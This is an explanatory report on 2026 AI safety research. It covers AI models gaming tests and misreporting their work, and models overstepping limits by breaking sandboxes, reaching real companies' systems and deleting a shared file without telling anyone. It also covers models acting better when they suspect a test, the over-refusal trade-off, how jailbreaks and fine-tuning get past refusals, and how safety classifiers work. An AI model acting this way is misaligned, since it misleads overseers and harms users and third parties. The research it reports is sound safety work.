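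Three measures reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehavior: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that the shortcut was permitted. The model still learned to take the shortcut, but it misbehaved less elsewhere.

The usual explanation is that permission changes what a model learns from cheating. Training a model on a shortcut it believes is forbidden may strengthen a general tendency to break rules, whereas taking the same shortcut with permission counts as following instructions. An earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues supports this. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user became hostile in unrelated conversations, but models trained on insecure code that the user had requested did not.

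In Countdown-Code, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the permission to cheat. But early in training it also made the model worse at solving problems honestly, and the model only partly recovered.

#### The British replication

Anthropic's models and training environments are private, so Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open-weight models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the only information about the cheats came from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

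The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Averaged over all the tests, the worst models misbehaved in roughly 4% to 13% of cases. Most of the increase came from one or two tests, especially one that measured how often a model would frame a colleague. One small Olmo model did so 65% of the time.

Golechha and colleagues also found that in two of the four models, training on the invented documents increased misbehaviour before the model had learned to cheat. Anthropic had not seen this effect. So at least in these models, some of the misbehaviour may come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

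Golechha and colleagues couldn't confirm the benefit of giving models permission to cheat either. On the two most affected tests, misbehaviour was highest with inoculation prompts, which give that permission. When a reader asked whether this contradicted Anthropic's findings, they replied that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

#### Cheating without the spread

A stronger challenge comes from *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, in which Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes. They used no documents or hints and let the models find the cheats themselves. Both models came to cheat habitually. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in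 some environments they had never seen.

Yet both models scored about zero on the same six tests of wider misbehaviour that Anthropic had used, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Both were capable of such misbehaviour, since they became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on bad examples.

Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the reverse of inoculation. They told a model, in extreme terms, that cheating was unsafe and unacceptable, but continued to reward it for cheating. If learning to break one rule encourages rule-breaking in general, this training should have led the model to break other rules too. The model briefly cheated less, then resumed, and never mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning. Its behaviour elsewhere hardly changed.

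They suspect that the invented documents matter because these may teach a model to see cheating as one trait of a malicious character. Their own training may also have been too short or too narrow, as nearly all of it was software work. One commenter on their results reported several failed, unpublished attempts to produce the effect through reinforcement learning. If that's right, the published record makes the effect look more common than it is.

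OpenAI's experience, quoted in the same discussion, supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. The company ran some of Anthropic's tests on a model from its own training and found no misbehaviour. However, that model had rarely succeeded in cheating during training, so there was little cheating that could spread to other behaviour.

Anthropic's result therefore shows that learning to cheat can lead to serious misbehaviour elsewhere, at least in a model that already knows about the cheats, but not that it usually does. There is better evidence that cheating can lead to more cheating, because this also happened in Countdown-Code and in Yudelson and Ivanov's models.

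### Better tests and hidden tests

Cheating spreads only if it earns reward, so the most direct remedy is to close the loopholes. Developers can keep the tests in files that the model can't change, and compare files after each attempt to detect tampering. They can also filter the examples a model imitates, keeping only those with correct solutions rather than all those that passed the tests. In Countdown-Code, this filtering was the most effective remedy, and the researchers had to do it only once.

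There are many loopholes to close. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of faulty grader. The simplest accepts any program that contains a particular comment. In a subtler one, the grader calculates the expected answers from the same data it passes to the program, so the program can change the expected answers by altering that data. Deng and colleagues point out that closing every loophole in advance becomes less realistic as training environments grow more complex and more like real workplaces.

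Hidden tests stop models from earning reward by special-casing the visible tests, because a model can't copy expected answers into its program if it never sees them. How much this helps again depends on how hard the task is. If hidden tests reject 95% of cheats, then in the simplified model above, cheating becomes less common on any task that honest attempts solve more than 5% of the time, but still becomes more common on harder ones. Developers could drop the harder tasks from training, but these include some of the tasks from which a model has most to learn.

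Hidden tests can also miss cases that nobody thought to include, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Khalifa and colleagues note that a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain an unintentional bug, so the gap between the two results is not a measure of cheating.

The tests also have to stay hidden from the model. In 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and retrieved the answer key to a cybersecurity benchmark. Wong and colleagues mention reward hacking as one suggested explanation for the break-in. A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, but it can also get into more places where the answers might be stored.

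*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* found that a model can learn to cheat even when every outcome in its training data is labelled correctly. Half of the reasoning in that data mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, so the model may have become preoccupied with tests by training on honest solutions.

Soubki and colleagues produced a simpler case with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and a small model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following nearly every wrong one. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time gives the correct answer twice as often as guessing, and for a model that is bad at arithmetic, copying is easier than working out the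 answer. The grading was already exact, so the developer would have had to change the questions to prevent this.

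## How often do current models cheat?

Measured cheating rates for 2026 models range from under 1% to well over half. They depend on the model, the task, the instructions and how the researcher defines cheating. The task can make a large difference. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found cheating in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks.

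### Three ways to count

The most direct way to detect cheating is to read the transcript of what an agent did. People are too slow to read thousands of transcripts, so researchers usually have a language model judge them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that such a judge was very good at spotting unambiguous cases in *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems with easy loopholes. But Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their judge overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a search for suspicious commands and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

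Another method is to set tasks that nobody can pass honestly. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, takes programming problems and changes the tests so that they contradict the description. For example, the description might ask for a function that adds two numbers while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A program can pass only by violating the description, so nobody has to judge whether the model cheated. The method can't show how often a model cheats when it could have succeeded honestly. It may also count some misunderstandings as cheating, because when a test contradicts the description, a programmer might reasonably assume that the test is right.

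A third method is to plant a loophole and log its use. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) does this with 89 adapted, realistic computing tasks. Each task's solution and tests are in an "admin" folder that the agent can open, and software logs every access to those files. The log is reliable, but it misses cheating that doesn't involve the folder, so the researchers call their rates a lower bound.

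These figures are a lower bound only if opening the folder is always cheating, which is debatable. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Reading the tests still makes a benchmark score meaningless, but a model that discloses it is hardly deceiving the user.

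The methods can give very different results for the same models. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks, and on EvilGenie, where none cheated on more than 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated the most of the four on the planted loopholes and the least on the impossible tasks. So a model doesn't have a single cheating rate that a good enough test could measure.

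### When nobody forbids the shortcut

Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles of medium difficulty. In each puzzle, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string called a flag. Solutions are available online, and the models could search the web.

When given no instructions about cheating, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of the tasks, and 78 of their 210 passes involved cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two of them without cheating. Almost all the cheating consisted of searching the web. An older DeepSeek model was the only one that never cheated, and it passed almost none of the tasks.

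Again, some of this may not count as cheating, since nobody had told the models not to look up the answers. The researchers therefore repeated the test with two different warnings. With a short rule against searching for solutions or reading the flag directly, attempts fell to 18.6% of tasks. With a longer warning that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, they fell to 8.5%. The second figure, which is not small, is the better estimate of how often these models break an explicit rule. In seven cases under the longer warning, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it.

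The share of puzzles the models solved honestly rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the short warning and 34.4% with the long one, presumably because some models that would have looked up the answer worked it out instead. But seven models that had not searched their own sandbox for flags began to do so under the long warning.

#### Looking for an answer that isn't there

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for a shortcut even when none exists. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, and asked for changes that the projects' programmers had made long ago. Gui removed the versions with those changes from the project history, cut off the network and let the agents read files but not change them. Each of eight models tried each task three times.

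Nearly every model looked for the finished answer. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a bug in Linux and guessed that it was taking a benchmark. It searched the project history for deleted versions, tried to reach the Linux website and scanned the disk for another copy of the code. When all of this failed, it wrote its own plan.

Models tended to look for answers on the harder tasks, and some did it far more than others. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so on nine of the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so on none, excluding one where checking the installed packages was part of the job. Gui's count is generous because it includes listing the system's software libraries, which programmers do all the time, and because it gives the kinds of attempt seen on each task, not the share of runs that contained one.

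Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, did nothing suspicious on any of the 20 tasks. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported in 2025, when Claude found future fixes in a project's history. That may be true of this trick, but on the hacking puzzles, where a shortcut was easy to reach, Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of tasks when nobody had told it not to, more than any of the other 21 models. This fell to 8.7% with the short rule and to zero with the longer warning.

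### What one sentence can prevent

Roth and colleagues varied how much they told the agent about the planted folder. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model opened the solution or the tests.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid any vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read the folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
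| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The column headings paraphrase the warnings. The researchers consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because a developer can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. That warning roughly halved cheating in four of the models, to between 12% and 25%. Explicit rules nearly eliminated cheating in those four, though GLM-5.2 got around a rule against reading the folder's contents by reasoning that running the files was not the same as reading them.

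Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more with a vague warning than with none. In one run, it reasoned about whether copying the solution counted as exploiting a vulnerability and concluded that copying was a valid way to solve the problem.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that warnings also work on impossible tasks. Of the tasks with one altered test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 43%, Opus 5.5 passed 5.6% and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, passed 3.3%. Every pass was a cheat in which the program handled the altered case separately so that the test would pass. Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks.

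| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

Sonnet did about as well as before on the original, solvable versions, but there were only 30 of them, so Ghosh could have detected only a large drop.

The most effective sentence doesn't mention any observer, so avoiding detection can't be the whole explanation. Another of Ghosh's experiments supports this. Ghosh gave Sonnet an extra tool and instructions that falsely described it as unrecorded and unreviewed. If the warnings had only taught Sonnet to avoid being seen, it should have cheated more, and through that tool. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 without the tool, and never used the tool to write a cheat.

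Models often cheat before honest attempts have failed, so a warning has to come early. In 16 of 55 cheats, the model wrote the special case into its first version of the program, before running any tests. In Roth and colleagues' runs with the vaguest warning, half of the first cheats came in the first quarter of the run.

Ghosh cautions that the warnings may stop working if training continues to reward cheating. Removing the opportunity to cheat is more dependable. Kouremetis and colleagues report that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. They also report that securing the test environment eliminated about 88% of the cheating.

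### Asking the model what it did

After each successful run, Ghosh asked the model to report what it had changed and why. The reports on all 55 cheats mentioned the special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention it in any of 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote nothing to the user. So a user who receives a program that passes its tests may not learn that it is wrong unless they ask.

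The models AISI tested were less forthcoming. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), all five models tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, for example by searching for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. When AISI staff later asked about this, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Ghosh's request was easier to answer honestly because Ghosh asked for an account of the work. AISI asked about suspicious or prohibited behaviour, and a model that believes its action was allowed can sincerely answer no.

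AISI tested each model in 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives a rate of 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, because AISI counted only the cheating that an automated monitor detected. The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In other cases, the reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

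A language model judge that read the whole record of each run caught all 55 cheats in Ghosh's main study and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, while fixed rules caught only 27 of the cheats. However, the cheats were simple and undisguised, and the judge was itself a Claude model. The record also has to include the steps as well as the result, because in three runs Sonnet changed a test so that it would pass, ran it and then restored the original, leaving no trace in the finished files.

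### Cheating outside benchmarks

Nobody has a good estimate of how often models cheat in ordinary work. Heavy users are best placed to notice, and their impressions can differ from the official results. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), a safety researcher describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as much worse behaved in practice than their system cards had suggested. The researcher's complaint is about conceptual and writing tasks, on which the models often seemed to barely try. This is one person's judgement, but it concerns work that most of these benchmarks leave out because a computer can't mark it.

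The cases with the clearest evidence come from security tests in which a model reached the real internet. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a mistake in its setup. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage.

A later AISI test had more serious consequences. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs (21%) it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity, so the rate doesn't apply to the products people use.

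Anthropic found four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had connected it by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million isn't a meaningful cheating rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to do anything similar. The search also first selected transcripts with signs of internet access, so it would have missed a coding agent that faked a test result offline.

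In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a wider review of unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Gui's models did much the same when they found the network blocked and started searching the disk. Working around a restriction in a benchmark wastes a few commands, but a restriction on someone else's website may protect people.

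### Are newer models cheating less?

The broadest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test has 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

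Gray Swan defines cheating broadly enough to include careless, harmful actions that are quite different from faking a test result. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on the same test. The gap between it and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be noise, but the two models may also differ in size and purpose.

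Several comparisons use the same test on older and newer Anthropic models, and most show less cheating in the newer ones. On impossible coding problems, the rate fell from 45.0% for Opus 4.6 to 37.5% for Mythos Preview, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. With an instruction not to cheat, it fell from 37.5% to 20.0%. The largest drop was in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

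The hacking puzzles are the exception. With no instructions about cheating, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat on 7 of the 23 puzzles, Opus 4.7 on 10 and Opus 4.8 on 15. Under the strictest warning, the counts were 1, 1 and 0. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can change a result by about four puzzles, so the rise from 7 to 15 is probably real, while the fall from 1 to 0 could be chance. For OpenAI's models, the count fell from 13 puzzles with GPT-5.4 to 5 with GPT-5.5.

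Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to cheat less on most tests, and Google's latest may have partly caught up with them. Models are still prone to cheat when a task is hard or impossible and an answer is within reach, especially when the instructions don't mention it. Even among the newest Claude models, the rate of cheating varies a lot with the test. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tied on Gray Swan's set of planted loopholes, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another set, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%.

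### Models that suspect a test

All these figures overstate a model's honesty if it behaves better when it suspects a test. There is little sign of this in most models. In peralice's experiment, telling Claude Fable 5.1 that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour lowered its cheating rate only from 57% to 53% of runs. But the same statement lowered the rate for its successor, Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%.

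This result is tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice chose that sentence because it had been the most revealing change in earlier tests. The sentence is also more explicit than anything a model would normally see. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with Fable 5.2's good scores. When peralice first looked at the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, most seemed to be the grader's mistakes. Looking more closely, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers its program used, in ways that hid what the program was doing.

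Anthropic measures whether a model suspects it is being tested partly by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes the system card for giving almost no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

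A rough calculation shows how much suspicion would be needed to explain the sandbox results. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 is really no more honest than Mythos 5, and would break out in 39% of scenarios if it never suspected a test. Suppose also that it never breaks out when it does. To bring the measured rate down to 3.1%, it would have to be suspicious in a share *s* of scenarios, where

39% × (1 − *s*) = 3.1%,

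which makes *s* about 92%. With the 43% from Anthropic's audits, the measured rate would still be 22%.

The sandbox may look more like a test than the audits do, so 92% isn't impossible. But suspicion doesn't eliminate cheating. In peralice's test, Fable 5.2 still cheated about a fifth as often after being told it was in a benchmark. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. A similar reduction in the sandbox would leave a rate of 8% even if the model were suspicious every time. So at least part of the improvement is probably real, though 3.1% may be well below the rate at which the model would cheat if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

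## Why does training a model to refuse not stop determined users?

Current models refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests. They do worse against jailbreaks, because a determined user can keep rewording a request.

In post-training, a model first learns to refuse by imitating example conversations in which people turned down harmful requests. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for refusing such requests and for answering others well. Neither step deletes what the model learned in pre-training, such as chemistry. Training only makes the model less likely to use that knowledge in certain replies.

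### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training fails. The first is that a model has competing objectives. Developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request where refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way, and the model sometimes complies.

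The second reason is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. For instance, it may have learned a rare language from the web, while its developers wrote their refusal examples in common languages.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests and tried 28 attacks on each. Each model complied with every request under at least one attack. Claude resisted one popular family of attacks completely, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless request presented in the same style. That training didn't protect it from other kinds of attack.

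Making models larger doesn't solve either problem. GPT-4 understood and sometimes complied with attacks that GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had resisted only because it couldn't understand them. Each new ability gives safety training more to cover, so Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found signs of the same gap in a newer open-weight model from OpenAI, though they tested only 70 requests.

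### Refusals a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined which tokens of a reply safety training changes. They compared versions of two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with and without safety training. At each position *k* in a harmful answer, they measured how much the two versions' predictions differed:

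*D*_KL(π_aligned(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*)).

Here *x* is the request, *y*_<*k* is the part of the answer before token *k*, and each π gives one version's probabilities for the next token. The result is 0 when the two versions make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin.

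The first words of a reply strongly affected whether the models refused. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of test requests and Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, these rates fell to as little as 2.1% and 1.0%, because the models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as one. Giving the safety-trained versions the beginning of a harmful answer raised the share of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%.

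Training lets determined users get past refusals for much the same reason that it allows cheating on tasks. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies that the model writes. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so there is almost nothing harmful after the opening for training to penalise. Example replies written by people don't fill this gap either, because people don't naturally write a reply that starts to help with a crime and then refuses halfway through.

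Qi and colleagues wrote such examples and trained models on them, which made the models more resistant to several kinds of attack. A training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, and the improvement continued well past the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity indicates harm more clearly as a harmful reply goes on, so the model has the information it needs to stop midway.

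Commercial models still have some of this weakness. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was generally harder to misuse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but slightly easier to misuse when someone else wrote the start of its reply.

### Reasoning about the rules

Developers now also train models to reason about their rules before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this helps models follow the company's policies and resist attempts to bypass them. It should help most with mismatched generalization, because a model that can work out what a strangely written request means can compare it with a rule, even if it has never seen a similar example.

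Reasoning helps less when the request is easy to understand but its purpose is unclear. The model must then decide whether the rule applies, and most of the evidence comes from the user. If a user claims to be a nurse, more reasoning can't establish whether that is true.

### Where refusal stands in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published results for requests that made no attempt at a jailbreak, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model helped with and the percentage of harmless requests it refused. None of the tests included external classifiers. "Claude.ai" means the model had the instructions Anthropic gives it on its consumer website.

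| Model | Helped with harmful request, model alone | Helped with harmful request, Claude.ai | Refused harmless request, model alone | Refused harmless request, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06 | 1.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91 | not offered | 0.03 | not offered |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

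Opus 5 did slightly worse on harmful requests than Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. Anthropic attributes this mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave too much detail. We can therefore learn little from these averages about the most dangerous requests, such as those about weapons.

Persistent users are a harder test. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful intents, meaning things a malicious user might want, from fraud to election interference. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three judge models, all from other developers, rated the reply harmful.

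In the strongest attack, another language model revised the request in response to the replies, for up to three rounds with several versions in each. This attack worked on 11.5% of the intents against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. Fixed disguises, which only change a request's form, succeeded in 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

Disguises of this kind were Wei and colleagues' main evidence for mismatched generalization in 2023, so developers seem to have largely closed that gap, at least for published disguises they could train against. Most attacks that still work make a harmful request look legitimate. Anthropic's reviewers saw the same pattern in Opus 5, whose failures were concentrated in requests with an innocent-looking context, such as fiction.

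A perfect score on plain requests can be a poor guide to how a model handles a persistent user. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 never helped with a plain harmful request about child safety, but Franco's strongest attack succeeded on 27.6% of the intents in that category. Franco's set includes less extreme requests, such as ones about getting around age checks, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

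Fable 5 did especially well on cybersecurity, where the strongest attack succeeded on 0.4% of intents, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8. This may not be due to the model alone, because Anthropic normally runs Fable 5 with external filters for cybersecurity and biology, and Franco doesn't report whether they were active.

Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable". That is fair for an attacker who would accept any harmful reply, since the study collected 1,620 from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. But for most of the intents tested, an attacker pursuing only that intent would have failed, at least with this attack and this number of attempts. A skilled person with more time would probably do better.

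In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the newer GPT-6 Astra also improved, refusing 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage, because the fixed jailbreak prompts in its system card came from attackers that had been targeting earlier models.

OpenAI also ran a stricter test in which attackers could adapt over several turns and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, but *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the results, describes its score as still far from 100%. It predicts that determined users will jailbreak the model and describes monitoring outside the model as the actual defence.

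### When the user can retrain the model

The attackers in Franco's and OpenAI's tests could only send text to the model and read its replies. Some customers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, which can quickly undo its refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. On a separate set of test requests, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four training updates and 87.9% after six. The training changed the first few tokens of the model's replies most, which helps explain why a few updates were enough. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals.

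Qi and colleagues reduced the damage by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the opening tokens. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can impose this limit and inspect the customer's examples. But nobody can impose the limit on someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, because that person chooses how to train the model.

Llama 2 is small and old, so the exact figures may not apply to current open-weight models. But people do use open-weight models that don't refuse. Franco ran one on local hardware to write the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so that the attacking model wouldn't refuse. Better refusals in one company's model don't stop someone from attacking it with another model.

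An external safeguard can back up a model's refusals only if the developer runs the model and the user can't retrain it. The developer can then screen every exchange. If a customer fine-tunes the refusals away, a filter on the developer's computers can still screen the replies, but it must catch everything by itself. With an open-weight model, the developer never sees the exchange, and the user can remove any filter that came with the model.

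### The cost of refusing more

A developer could train a model to refuse anything that looks risky, but many legitimate requests look just like harmful ones. A programmer who maintains software and a thief who wants to break into it can both ask a model to find security flaws in the code. A biologist developing a vaccine may ask the same questions about a virus as someone who wants to spread it.

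Developers have to use rough proxies for the user's intention. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 let it look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. They block the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often don't have the source code. The rule also blocks people who, as Anthropic acknowledges, have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

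Even a small increase in caution can affect many honest users, because they vastly outnumber malicious ones. With Claude.ai's instructions, Opus 5 helps with fewer harmful requests than it does without them, but it also refuses more harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects are harmful. At the rates in the table, the Claude.ai version would give about two fewer harmful replies and refuse about 38 more harmless requests. That may be worthwhile if the two replies would have encouraged someone to harm themselves, but not if they would have repeated information easily found in a library.

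Better training can make a model handle harmful requests more safely and refuse fewer harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improves on its predecessors in both ways. But if an attacker and a defender send the same request, the model needs information from outside the conversation to treat them differently. OpenAI therefore has Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk.

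Anthropic instead relied on external filters for much of the caution in Fable 5. The model itself is very permissive and refused only 0.01% of harmless requests when tested alone. The filters can be extremely strict. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, saw nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. Other testers counted refusals on about 35% of the tasks in a benchmark of long agent tasks.

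So moving the safeguards outside the model did not prevent disruption for biologists and security researchers, but it did help limit that disruption to certain subjects. When a filter stops Fable 5, the less capable Opus 4.8 can answer instead, which Anthropic considers much better for the user than an outright refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. A separate filter also lets a developer tighten or relax the rules on a dangerous subject without retraining the main model.

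## How do input and output classifiers work?

A classifier scores how likely an exchange is to be harmful, and the software around the main model blocks the exchange if the score passes a threshold. The developer chooses the examples of harm the classifier learns from and sets the threshold.

### One request through the system

Suppose a user wants help growing a dangerous virus and has found a wording that the main model won't refuse. In a typical system, the request goes through these steps:

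1. A classifier scores the request before the model answers. If the score is too high, the model never starts.
2. If the request passes, the model begins its reply, and the classifier updates the score as the reply grows.
3. If the exchange starts to look suspicious, the software passes it to a larger and more accurate classifier.
4. If the final score is over the threshold, the software cuts the reply off. The user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

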